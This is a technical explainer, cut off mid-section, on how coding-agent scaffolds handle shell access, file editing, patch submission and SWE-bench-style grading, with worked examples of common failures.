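# Tools for coding agents: shell access, file editing, patch submission and how they fail

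## What a scaffold does during a coding task

A coding agent is software that takes a request such as "fix this bug", works through source code with the help of a language model, and returns changed files. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the open-source OpenHands. Every coding agent has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which many writers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It sends text to the model, runs the commands the model writes, opens and changes files, and sends back the results.

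On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops; it has no loop and no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. Its context window is the most text it can take in during one call, measured in tokens (pieces of text a few characters long). Any information it has about a particular repository (a project's files and their recorded history) must come from its training or pass through that window. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the model, which proposes actions, from the program around it, which determines which observations are available, which actions are allowed and how the system recovers from a failure.

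### Tools and tool calls

In a coding task, an agent mostly uses three tools. The shell runs a command, as a programmer would in a terminal, and returns its output. The file editor displays a file or changes part of it. The submit action marks the work as finished and hands it in.

To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured piece of output that the scaffold parses and executes. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its parts: an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input. A call to a shell tool might look like this:

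```json
{"id": "call_03", "name": "shell", "input": {"command": "ls shop/tests"}}
```

The command runs only when the scaffold reads this line from the model and passes `ls shop/tests` to a shell. The scaffold then returns the listing under the same identifier so that the model can match the result to the request.

The tool schema makes such a call possible by giving the names and types of the arguments a tool accepts. Here it would declare one string argument, `command`. The scaffold sends the schema to the model with a prose description. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only this declaration and the results, never the tool's code. If the scaffold kills any command after 60 seconds and the description doesn't mention it, the model gets no sign of the limit until a command is killed.

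Some scaffolds don't use a schema and instead extract the command from the model's ordinary text, for instance from a code block in an agreed place. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent, a very small scaffold by the maintainers of SWE-bench (the benchmark described below), used this method, and version 2 switched to tool calls.

### The loop

Stripped of everything optional, a scaffold is a short loop:

```
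history = instructions + tool schemas + task
repeat:
    if a limit on steps, time or cost is reached: stop
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    for each tool call in output:
        if it is the submit action: hand in the work and stop
        result = run the call, or write an error message
        add result to history
```

The prompt and the messages a scaffold adds during a task can affect the result. In the set-up of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the prompt tells the model not to modify the project's tests, because the graders will use their own copies and a sensible change could fail them if it renames a method. The scaffold also reminds the model after each turn how many tokens remain.

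The loop normally continues after a failed call. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) reports that in mini-SWE-agent, badly formatted output and commands that take too long both produce an error message, which the scaffold adds to the history before calling the model again. This is useful when the message explains the mistake, but the loop can continue for a long time if the model keeps repeating it.

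Scaffolds vary considerably in when they stop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the stop conditions of eleven systems, based on their source code. Claude Code stops when the model ends its turn, with no separate submit action. Google's Gemini CLI does the same but adds a limit, which is 100 turns by default. Hermes, from Nous Research, allows 90 iterations, and it can reject a final answer and continue the loop if the model has changed code files without producing fresh evidence that they work. Pi, a deliberately minimal system, has no such limit. Recent versions of mini-SWE-agent stop after a set number of malformed outputs in a row.

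When the loop ends, the accumulated history is a full record of the run, including the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. This record is called a trajectory, also known as a transcript or trace.

Since the model has no memory between calls, a simple scaffold sends the whole history again with every call. If the opening prompt is *p* tokens long and each step adds *r* tokens of output and results, call *n* contains *p* + (*n* − 1)*r* tokens, and the first *n* calls together contain *np* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2. With *p* = 3,000 and *r* = 1,000, the twelfth call contains 14,000 tokens and the hundredth 102,000. A run of 100 calls sends 5.25 million tokens in total, about fifty times as many as a run of twelve. The token counts are invented, but the run lengths are realistic. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded, one ordinary run took 12 steps, others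 took more than 100, and some continued until the context window was full. If a command prints ten thousand useless lines, every later call includes them unless the scaffold shortens or summarises old results.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

Researchers who want to measure such a system need tasks with a checkable answer. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took theirs from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

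For each task, the agent gets the repository from before the human fix and the text of the issue. That text includes comments only if they were written before work on the fix began, so that they do not reveal the solution. The agent does not see the human fix or the tests that came with it. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix adds or removes about 33 lines, so a large part of the job is finding where to make the change.

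Two groups of hidden tests determine whether a task is resolved. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is applied, so they check whether the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that nothing else broke. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as resolved only if all of them pass, and a test missing from the log counts as failed. A change that fixes the bug but breaks one pass-to-pass test therefore gets no credit. The resolve rate is the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks.

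Other benchmarks have adopted the format. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results on it and on a Java counterpart with the same measure, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists further descendants for issues with images, new features and longer jobs. All of these benchmarks are limited because their hidden tests measure agreement with one particular set of expectations. Anthropic's engineers found failed runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved the problem, but in a way that the original project's tests did not accept.

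The evaluation harness is the program that gives an agent these tasks and grades the results. It is easily confused with the scaffold because writers call both "the harness". Barbaste and colleagues distinguish them by what they wrap. A scaffold wraps a model so that it can act, and an evaluation harness wraps a whole agent so that somebody can test it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a score for "an agent" always measures the model and its scaffold together.

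### How to read a patch

What the evaluation harness grades is a patch, a text description of the changes between two versions of a set of files. In the first SWE-bench experiments there was no loop at all: Jimenez and colleagues put the issue and some retrieved files into a prompt, and the model had to write the patch directly. An agent can instead edit the files and leave it to a program to work out the difference. Either way the result looks something like this:

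```diff
--- a/shop/pricing.py
+++ b/shop/pricing.py
@@ -41,7 +41,7 @@
 def bulk_discount(quantity):
     """Return the discount rate for an order."""
     rate = 0.0
-    if quantity > 10:
+    if quantity >= 10:
         rate = 0.05
     if quantity >= 100:
         rate = 0.10
```

The first two lines name the old and new versions of the file. The line with the @ signs opens a hunk, which is one area where the versions differ. In the notation GNU documents for its `diff` program, each pair of numbers is a starting line and a line count, so this hunk covers seven lines from line 41 in both versions. A minus sign marks a line that the change removes, and a plus sign marks one that it adds. The remaining lines, which begin with a space, are the same in both versions and help the program that applies the patch find the right place.

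The format has no way to say "replace this character". Changing `>` to `>=` means removing one line and adding another.

### One run from issue to submission

The following invented run could produce the patch above. The repository belongs to a web shop, and the issue reads: "Orders of exactly 10 items get no bulk discount. Our price list promises it for 10 or more."

**Search.** The model writes a shell call with the command `grep -rn "quantity > 10" shop/`, which looks for that text in every file of the folder. Two lines come back:

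```
shop/pricing.py:44:    if quantity > 10:
shop/pricing.py:71:    if quantity > 10:
```

Without the quotation marks, the shell treats `>` as an instruction to write the output to a file called `10`. The command finishes without an error, but the model receives an empty result, which looks as though the text occurs nowhere, and the stray file in the repository may end up in the patch. Relative file paths can also cause errors. Anthropic's engineers noticed that models sometimes got them wrong after the agent had moved out of the project's main folder, so they changed their tools to require full paths.

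**Read.** The model calls the editor to display lines 41 to 75. Line 44 belongs to the discount, and line 71 belongs to a shipping rule for orders of *more than* 10 items, which is correct as it stands. Choosing line 44 is the only step here that takes some understanding of the problem, but it also depends on the tool. If the scaffold cuts output off after 20 lines, the model never receives the shipping rule.

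**Edit.** The model then writes this call, in which `\n` stands for a line break:

```json
{"id": "call_06", "name": "edit_file", "input": {
  "path": "/repo/shop/pricing.py",
  "old_text": "    rate = 0.0\n    if quantity > 10:",
  "new_text": "    rate = 0.0\n    if quantity >= 10:"}}
```

The model quotes two lines to change one because the comparison occurs twice in the file, and an editor like Anthropic's makes a replacement only if the old text matches exactly one place. A call that quoted line 44 alone, or got its indentation wrong, would return an error and use up a step. A more permissive editor might accept line 44 alone and change line 71 instead. It would then report success to the model, even though the edit had left the bug in place and damaged the shipping rule.

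**Check.** The model runs a one-line Python command that prints `bulk_discount(10)` and gets 0.05. It then runs the project's existing tests, which pass. This step, too, can go wrong even when the model's reasoning is sound. A test command that waits for keyboard input hangs until the scaffold kills it. If Python loads an installed copy of the shop's code instead of the edited files, the command prints the old answer, 0.0, even though the fix is correct, and the model may start changing a line that is already right.

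**Submit.** The model takes the submit action, which in the set-up documented by EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, means printing a fixed marker line followed by the patch. If the model reaches the step limit just before submitting, or writes "The bug is fixed" and never submits, some scaffolds hand in nothing, even though the corrected file is on disk.

The evaluation harness applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs the hidden tests. A fail-to-pass test checks that an order of 10 items gets the discount. Pass-to-pass tests cover orders of 9 and 11 items, and another checks that 10 items do not qualify for the shipping rule. The patch passes all the tests, so the task counts as resolved. If the editor had changed line 71, both the discount test and the shipping test would have failed. A good patch can also fail because the grading set-up is faulty. Anthropic inspected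 failed tasks and found some in which the model had behaved correctly and the test environment was broken.

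## The shell as the agent's only tool

With shell access, an agent can pass any command to a command-line interpreter such as bash, and so do nearly everything a programmer can do in a terminal. `grep` searches the code, `pytest` runs the tests, `pip install` fetches a missing library and `git diff` lists the changes so far. The agent doesn't strictly need a file editor either, since ordinary commands can change files:

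```bash
# sed: replace one piece of text with another
sed -i 's/colour/color/' shop/labels.py

# heredoc: write the lines up to the marker EOF into a file
cat > shop/limits.py << 'EOF'
BULK_MINIMUM = 10
EOF

# Python: make the change in a short program
python3 -c "from pathlib import Path; p = Path('NOTES.md'); p.write_text(p.read_text().replace('Beta', 'Stable'))"
```

### One session or a new shell each time

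A running shell has a working directory (the folder in which its commands run) and a set of variables. A scaffold can keep one shell open for the whole task, which makes a persistent session, or it can start a fresh subshell for every command and let it end when the command does. Suppose the model makes these three calls, one after another:

```bash
cd /repo/shop/tests
export SHOP_MODE=test
pytest test_pricing.py
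```

In a persistent session, the tests run in the right folder with `SHOP_MODE` set. If each call runs in a fresh subshell, the first two calls have no lasting effect. The third starts in the default folder, say `/repo`, and `pytest` reports that it can't find the file. That mistake is easy to correct, but losing a `cd` does more harm when the next command works in any folder. If the model calls `cd build` and then `rm -rf *` in a separate call, it deletes the contents of the project's main folder. File changes persist in both designs because they are on disk.

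The remedy is to set the directory and any environment variables in the same command that needs them, as in `cd /repo/shop/tests && SHOP_MODE=test pytest test_pricing.py`. mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* recommends such prefixes and notes that some models, including Claude, write them without being asked.

In a persistent session, the scaffold has to work out where each command's output ends, because the connection to a live shell doesn't signal when a command has finished. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a shell tool that Claude models can call, describes a scaffold that sends an `echo` with a random string after each command and reads output until that string appears.

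Some ordinary mistakes keep the marker from being printed. If the model writes `echo it's done`, the apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, so bash treats the following `echo` line as more of the quoted text and the scaffold keeps waiting. A fresh subshell would reach the end of the command and report the unmatched quote at once. A program that waits for keyboard input also blocks the session, and it may read the marker line as its input. The command `exit` ends the session. mini-SWE-agent's maintainers had tried other ways to detect the end of a command, such as watching process IDs or waiting for the shell's prompt to return, and found them all unreliable. Interrupting a stuck command could also garble the output of later ones.

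Claude Code keeps only some of the shell's state between commands. According to Anthropic, it runs each command in a separate process, but in the main session a successful `cd` carries over to the next command if the new directory is inside an allowed folder. If the new directory is outside, Claude Code returns to the project folder and adds a note to the result. Exported variables don't carry over.

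Fresh subshells may even help the model. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and other members of the SWE-bench team, suggests that models may often do better with less hidden state. In a persistent session, the effect of `pytest test_pricing.py` can depend on a `cd` forty calls earlier, whereas a command in a fresh subshell has to contain the path itself. The tutorial bases its suggestion on impressions from practice and gives no measurements.

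### Timeouts, interactive programs and missing output

Both designs need a time limit. The tutorial's agent and Anthropic's sample code each stop a command after 30 seconds. In a persistent session, the scaffold has to kill the shell and everything the command started, then open a new session, so one hung command also resets the working directory and clears the shell's variables. Anthropic's sample then returns only an error message, without any test results printed in the first 30 seconds. A working test suite that takes two minutes will time out every time unless the model runs a smaller part of it.

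Interactive programs hang because nobody is there to press a key. `vim` opens a full-screen editor and `less` shows one page of text, and both then wait for input. Anthropic rules out both, along with password prompts. Some tools open a pager like `less` automatically, so Lieret and colleagues set the variable `PAGER` to `cat`, which prints everything at once. They also switch off progress bars.

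Output that is too long causes problems that are harder to notice. Anthropic's API rejects a request that exceeds the size limit, so the scaffold must shorten long results first. The sample code keeps the first 100 lines and adds a note with the total number of lines. But `pytest` prints its summary of failures last, so on a long run this rule removes the most useful lines. The model can get them by running `pytest | tail -n 20`, which keeps the last 20 lines, but then the exit status, a number that is 0 for success, no longer shows whether the tests passed. By default, bash gives a pipeline the exit status of its last program, and `tail` succeeds even when the tests fail, so a scaffold that reports the exit status will report a success.

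### Edits that go wrong although the command succeeds

In the invented web shop from the earlier run, `if quantity > 10:` occurs twice in `pricing.py`, in the faulty discount on line 44 and in the correct shipping rule on line 71. A model with only a shell might write:

```bash
sed -i 's/quantity > 10/quantity >= 10/' shop/pricing.py
```

The command changes both lines, which fixes the discount but breaks the shipping rule. It prints nothing and exits with status 0. If the model had left out the spaces and searched for `quantity>10`, `sed` would have found no match and changed nothing, again with no output and status 0. The correct command, which limits the replacement to line 44 by starting the expression with `44s`, also prints nothing. The model can't tell from the result alone which of the three cases occurred.

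A heredoc can go wrong through quoting:

```bash
cat > shop/banner.py << EOF
BANNER = "Orders over $50 ship free"
EOF
```

Because the first `EOF` has no quotation marks, bash fills in variables before it writes the text. It reads `$50` as the variable `$5`, which is normally empty, followed by a zero. The file now contains the text "Orders over 0 ship free", but it is still valid Python and loads without an error. Writing the first `EOF` as `'EOF'` prevents the substitution.

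A model can catch mistaken edits by running `git diff` after each one, which takes an extra step. It can also make the edit in a Python script that first counts how often the old text occurs and stops with an error unless it occurs exactly once. This exposes mistakes that would otherwise go unreported, but the model has to write the check again each time.

### What SWE-agent added to the shell

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put the safeguards into the scaffold instead. They argued that language models are a new kind of computer user, with different strengths and weaknesses from people, and need their own interface. They kept the shell but added a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files.

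The viewer displayed at most 100 numbered lines at a time and showed how many lines were above and below them. To change line 44, the model gave the range `44:44` and the replacement text, and the viewer then displayed the edited region automatically. If a search had more than 50 results, the scaffold returned none of them and suggested a narrower query. SWE-agent's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, the project's documentation, explains that the directory search listed only the files with a match because showing more context had confused the model.

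After every edit, the scaffold ran a linter, a program that inspects code without running it, to check for syntax errors, bad indentation, undefined names and duplicate arguments. If the linter found an error, the scaffold undid the edit and showed the model the error, the code as edited, and the original code. All three proved useful during development. For instance, the model repeated a faulty edit more often when it wasn't shown the edited code.

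The check also made some edits harder. To remove an argument from a function's signature, a model had to remove every use of it first or in the same edit, because otherwise the linter would find an undefined name. The check could not have caught the `sed` mistake above, since a wrong `>=` is still valid Python.

Yang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. They then removed or changed one part at a time:

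| Set-up | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent, complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search that shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
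| Shell-only agent, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Shell-only agent, without one | 7.3% |

The paper's headline gain over the shell, 10.7 percentage points, is the difference between the first row and the last. But the complete SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt and that shell-only agent did not. The gain is 7.0 points when both have one and 9.0 when neither does. Some of the remaining gain may come from tuning, because the researchers chose SWE-agent's settings by trying several on development tasks, while they adapted the shell-only agent from an earlier project called InterCode. Even the plain shell was a large improvement over having no loop, since the same model resolved 2.7% of these tasks when it had to write a patch directly from retrieved files.

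Removing the editor lowered the score most. The agent then had to use `sed` or rewrite whole files, and it scored about the same as the shell-only agent even though it still had the viewer and the search commands. The syntax check added 3.0 points, or nine tasks. Six repeated runs of the complete system resolved between 52 and 56 tasks, so a difference of nine is somewhat larger than the usual variation between runs. The set of resolved tasks varied much more than the total, with 98 tasks resolved in at least one of the six runs.

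Even with these tools, edits often failed. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, 1,185 runs (51.7%) included at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. The first failure may not have caused the later ones, because difficult edits are more likely to fail on both the first attempt and the second. But repetition was clearly part of the problem, since when the agent gave up on an edit, it had failed an average of 5.6 times in a row.

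The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, sort the unresolved Lite runs by cause. It attributed 23.4% to loops of failed edits and 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. These shares are rough, since its labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of a sample of only 15 runs. Still, they suggest that most of the unresolved runs would have failed even with a perfect editor.

### Why a bare shell caught up

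In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that drops nearly all of this. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, with somewhat more code for connecting to models and running commands. Its only tool is bash. It runs each command in a fresh subshell and keeps the whole history without shortening old results. At release it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The project page, *Nano SWE Agent*, now reports a score above 74% and recommends it over SWE-agent as the default choice. SWE-bench's maintainers also use mini-SWE-agent as a shared standard for comparing models.

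Scores kept rising with newer models. The testing company Vals AI archived its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as saturated. At the leaderboard's last update, on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, both with mini-SWE-agent.

The maintainers' explanation is that models became capable enough to work without special tools. The leaderboard largely supports this. With the same shell-only scaffold, scores range from 7.8% for Command A, through 33.6% for GPT OSS 120B, to 97.0%, so the differences come from the models, and a strong model can evidently do well with only a shell. Testing whether a better interface would still help requires running the same model in both set-ups. The leaderboard has a few such pairs. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code.

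One way a model can be more capable is by coping better with long histories. A model that can find the relevant line in a long history has less need of a 100-line viewer. Much of SWE-agent's design limited how much text the model had to read, and this helped in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.0 points lower when the full history was kept and 5.3 points lower when whole files were displayed. mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history, and Claude Opus 5 used about 1.09 million tokens per task with it.

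Another explanation is practice. Developers now train models on agent tasks, and there is indirect evidence that this includes shell use. Anthropic says the schema for its bash tool is built into Claude, so scaffolds don't send one. mini-swe-agent's project page recommends the scaffold to researchers who fine-tune models or train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. The 2024 results also fit this explanation. One worked example raised the shell-only agent's score from 7.3% to 11.0%, but SWE-agent's only from 16.3% to 18.0%. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have lacked a routine for working in a shell. The example supplied part of one, and training on many such runs could plausibly supply the rest.

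The scores don't show whether practice or general ability caused the rise, because newer models have more of both. A direct test would be to train a copy of one model on shell tasks, then run both versions with and without SWE-agent's editor. If the editor helped only the untrained version, practice would be the better explanation. Familiarity with the benchmark may also account for some of the rise, since the human fixes are public on GitHub and a model trained on them would need less help from any tool. The 2024 and 2026 scores also come from different subsets of the benchmark, Lite and Verified, but a change from 11% to 97% is far too large for the choice of subset to explain.

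### Checking a command before it runs

These developments did not make the shell safer, but a scaffold can still inspect a command before passing it on. The simplest check is a list of permitted programs. Anthropic's sample code allows nine, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, and rejects operators such as `|` and `>` when they stand as separate words. It misses `cat data.txt|grep x`, where the operator has no spaces around it. Anthropic therefore describes the list as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and relies on isolation for real protection, running the whole session inside a container or virtual machine. These restrictions would also block `sed`, Python and heredocs written to a file, leaving a shell-only agent unable to edit files.

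A different kind of check tests whether a command is valid. Althoubi (2026) built one in *Look Before You Leap* and tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. A fifth of them (1,986) were valid examples from tldr, a collection of command-line help pages written by volunteers. Althoubi altered such examples to make four equally large groups of invalid commands: those with broken syntax, a nonexistent program, an invalid long option (such as `--colour` for a tool that lacks it), or an invalid short option (such as `-q`).

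The checker first ran `bash -n`, which parses a command without executing it, and used `which` to look for the program. It then compared the command's flags with those it could extract from the program's help text and manual. Together the three checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. A typical check took 2.55 milliseconds once the checker had read the program's help text.

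The syntax and program checks caught every error in their two groups, which made up half of the invalid commands, and raised no false alarms. This result follows from the design, since Althoubi also used `bash -n` and `which` to confirm that those commands were invalid. The flag check caught 91.6% of the bad options and caused all 198 false alarms, each time because it had failed to extract a valid option from the tool's help text. When it found no options at all in the help text, it let the command through.

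Althoubi also tried a version that skips options with one dash and several letters, such as `-rn`, which may be a single option or two short ones combined. False alarms fell to 7.0%. The detection rate stayed at 95.8%, but it could not have fallen because none of the artificial errors had that form. In real use, the exemption might let some mistakes through. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when the syntax or program check fails, and treating a doubtful flag as a warning.

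All the errors in the benchmark were synthetic, and four out of five commands were invalid, whereas all 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the full checker would catch 19 of the 20 bad ones but also flag 98 good ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. The two exact checks avoid this problem, apart from a few known gaps, such as `which` not finding aliases or functions defined in the session. The tests also come from a single Linux machine.

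Many invalid commands produce an error message without a check, so a check is most useful when the error would come too late. `bash -n` finds an unclosed quote before it can block a persistent session. If the model misspells the name of a code formatter and sends its output to `pricing.py` with `>`, bash empties the file before reporting that the program doesn't exist. Checking that the program exists before running the command prevents this loss. The `sed` command that broke the shipping rule would pass all three checks, because its syntax is correct, the program exists and `-i` is a real option. Althoubi tested misplaced edits separately, with methods that compare an edit with the contents of the file.

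## Submitting work: from the agent's files to a graded patch

Handing in work looks like a single event, but the submit action is only the first of four steps between an edited file and a score:

1. The agent signals that it has finished.
2. The scaffold collects the changes, usually with `git diff`.
3. The evaluation harness applies the resulting patch to a fresh copy of the repository.
4. The evaluation harness runs the hidden tests.

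Suppose an agent working on the web shop has changed `>` to `>=` on line 44 of `pricing.py`, which is the whole fix. If the agent never signals that it has finished, if the change doesn't get into the patch, or if the patch doesn't apply, the task can score zero, as if the agent had done nothing.

### Signalling that the work is finished

In SWE-agent, the model signals that it has finished with a dedicated command, `submit`. The scaffold then generates a patch from all the edits so far, submits it and closes the shell.

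In mini-SWE-agent, the model signals that it has finished by running an `echo` command that prints a predefined marker. The scaffold ends the run when a command's output begins with that marker. The version 1 prompt reproduced in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* includes an instruction to send this command by itself and a warning that the model can't continue working afterwards.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a study that trains coding agents by reinforcement learning, adds a separate preparation step. One tool writes the selected source changes to a file, `patch.txt`, without submitting them. The model then submits with a shell command of this form:

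```bash
echo MARKER && cat patch.txt
```

Small mistakes matter when submitting a patch. If the model prints the patch before the marker, the output no longer begins with the marker, so under mini-SWE-agent's rule the run continues. If the model writes `patch.txt`, then fixes one more line and submits without updating the file, the graders receive the old patch without the last fix.

Other scaffolds have no submit action. In OpenJarvis' *mini swe agent*, a variant of mini-SWE-agent, the run ends at the first turn without a tool call, and the scaffold collects the `git diff`. A model needs no special command to submit and can simply write "The bug is fixed", but it can also submit by accident if it writes "Next I'll run the tests" without attaching the call.

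An agent can submit too early, whatever signal it uses. In the web shop, it might submit right after editing line 44 and miss a second function that repeats the old rule. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) offers some evidence on how often runs go wrong at the last step. Its method has the agent continue again from different points in a failed run and counts how many continuations succeed. In 9 of 60 failed runs, success was still possible until the final step, when the agent submitted or ran out of budget. More often the run went wrong much earlier, at a median of 27% of the way through.

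### Reaching a limit first

A run can also end when the agent uses up its steps, money or time. The scaffold and the benchmark then determine what happens to the files, and this can change a model's score considerably.

In the 2024 SWE-agent experiments, each task had a budget of $4, and the scaffold automatically submitted any existing edits when a run exceeded it. With GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark, 20 of the 630 runs that ended this way (3.2%) resolved the task, compared with 266 of the 1,589 runs (16.7%) in which the model submitted by itself. Another 48 runs reached the limit without an edit, leaving nothing to submit. Automatic submission helped Claude 3 Opus more, accounting for 35 of its 241 successes, because that model hit the limit more often than it submitted by itself.

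When the version 1 loop of mini-SWE-agent reaches a limit, it returns only a status and a message, so another program has to collect the agent's changes.

*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) shows how common such endings can be. It used mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 75 steps for 8,649 runs by three models. Of the 3,068 runs that failed, 2,075 had submitted an incorrect patch and 820 had reached the step limit. The other 173 had submitted an empty patch, produced a patch that the graders couldn't evaluate, or stopped because of an API error. Some of the 820 may well have had a working fix on disk. The success rate was 64.5% across all runs and 72.9% among those that submitted a gradable patch. Some toolkits report both kinds of figure. AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide*, for example, lists a `submitted_accuracy` alongside the ordinary accuracy.

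Other benchmarks grade whatever the agent has produced by the deadline. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark built on software for running AI models in production, stops an agent after 210 minutes or 350 steps and still grades its patch. Only 42 attempts (2.4%) reached one of these limits and failed.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule with a 50-minute limit. The benchmark has 642 tasks and is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those runs passed anyway. If the protocol had required a submit action, the model would have scored about 85% instead of 94.9% with the same files on disk.

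In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had usually failed to find a fix by the time it ran out of money, and Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would not help much. Gemini, tested on a different benchmark, had usually finished the fix by the time it ran out of time. Discarding unsubmitted work therefore throws away far more finished fixes from a strong but slow model than it did from a weak one.

A warning can help the agent finish in time. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild whole programs, tells the agent to wrap up and make sure its solution compiles when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain.

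Clock time also includes delays unrelated to the agent, such as a busy model server, so a limit on it could give two identical agents different scores if one runs at a busier hour. Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore offers a separate limit on working time. According to UK AISI's *setting limits*, working time excludes time spent waiting for a model connection or retrying a failed request.

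### Collecting the changes

After the signal or the deadline, the scaffold has to turn the state of the files into a patch. Plain `git diff` leaves out new files that git isn't yet tracking. If the agent moves the discount threshold into a new file, `shop/limits.py`, and imports it in `pricing.py`, the patch would contain the import but not the file, and every test that loads `pricing.py` would crash.

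The code in *Overview of Tools*, the documentation for a set of tools adapted from SWE-agent, closes this gap with two commands:

```bash
git add -A
git diff --cached
```

The `add` command stages every change, including new files, and `diff --cached` then shows the staged changes. Files on the project's git ignore list still don't appear.

Staging everything also picks up files that the agent meant to delete. Agents often write a small script to reproduce a bug, and a forgotten `reproduce.py` becomes part of the patch. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent's patches added a median of 12 lines, compared with 7 in the human fixes for the same tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute the extra lines largely to reproduction code. In the worked example in their prompt, the agent deletes the script just before submitting.

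A leftover script usually doesn't affect the score because nothing imports it. It can matter if the test runner picks it up, or if it has the same name as a hidden test file. The preparation tool in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* avoids most leftovers by writing only selected source changes to the patch, but any such filter must keep every file that the fix needs.

Changes outside the repository don't appear in the diff. If the agent gets the shop's tests to pass in its own container by installing a newer version of a library, they will fail in a fresh container that has the old version. Adding the new version to the project's list of requirements may not help. In the original SWE-bench procedure, the evaluation harness installs the project before it applies the model's patch, so it doesn't install the newer version.

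An empty patch changes no file, so it can't resolve a SWE-bench task because the fail-to-pass tests still fail. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) found that empty patches from SWE-agent typically followed repeated invalid edits, output that the scaffold couldn't parse, or repeating cycles of tool calls. For one small model, GPT-5-nano, replacing the text-based editor reduced the number of empty patches from 233 to 36, which suggests that the agent had often identified what to change but failed to write the change to the file.

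An agent can also submit an empty patch after editing the file. Suppose it fixes line 44 and then commits the change, as a careful programmer would. The corrected file is now the recorded version, so `git diff --cached` finds no difference and the patch is empty. A scaffold can prevent this by comparing the files with the commit the task started from. The agent can also lose its work if it runs `git stash`, which sets changes aside, to check the old behaviour again and then submits without restoring them.

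### Applying the patch

In the first SWE-bench experiments, in 2023, the model had to write the patch text itself, including the line numbers and the unchanged context lines around each edit, and many of these patches didn't apply. Claude 2 wrote 2,281 patches for the 2,294 tasks, but only 988 applied, and 302 of those applied only after the evaluation harness had repaired them by removing unnecessary context lines and recalculating the numbers in the headers. GPT-4, which Jimenez and colleagues tested on a quarter of the tasks to save money, wrote 573 patches, of which 85 applied, 59 of them only after repair.

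A patch that doesn't apply scores zero, however good its code is, but formatting was only part of the problem. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks, so fewer than one in twenty of its applicable patches solved the task.

When an agent edits files and git generates the patch, git takes the line numbers and surrounding text from the files, which removes this source of error. Some recent studies still check separately whether patches apply. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests that reproduce bugs, reports the share of patches that apply without errors, since a test can't run until its patch is applied.

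A well-formed patch can still conflict with the hidden tests, because the benchmark adds those tests as a patch too. Jimenez and colleagues apply the test patch first and the model's patch second. Suppose the web shop's agent corrects line 44 and also updates an old expectation in `test_pricing.py`, and the hidden patch rewrites the same lines of that test file. The agent's patch no longer matches the file, so it fails to apply. If the automatic repair also fails, the task scores zero, even though the change to `pricing.py` was right.

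### The grading protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

The same collision occurred in the original SWE-Bench Pro, with the order reversed. Its verifier, the part of the evaluation harness that runs the hidden tests, worked in the container the agent had just used and applied the test patch on top of the agent's files. In 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the test patch failed to apply because the agent had edited snapshots (saved outputs that tests compare with new ones) or other test data that the patch also changed.

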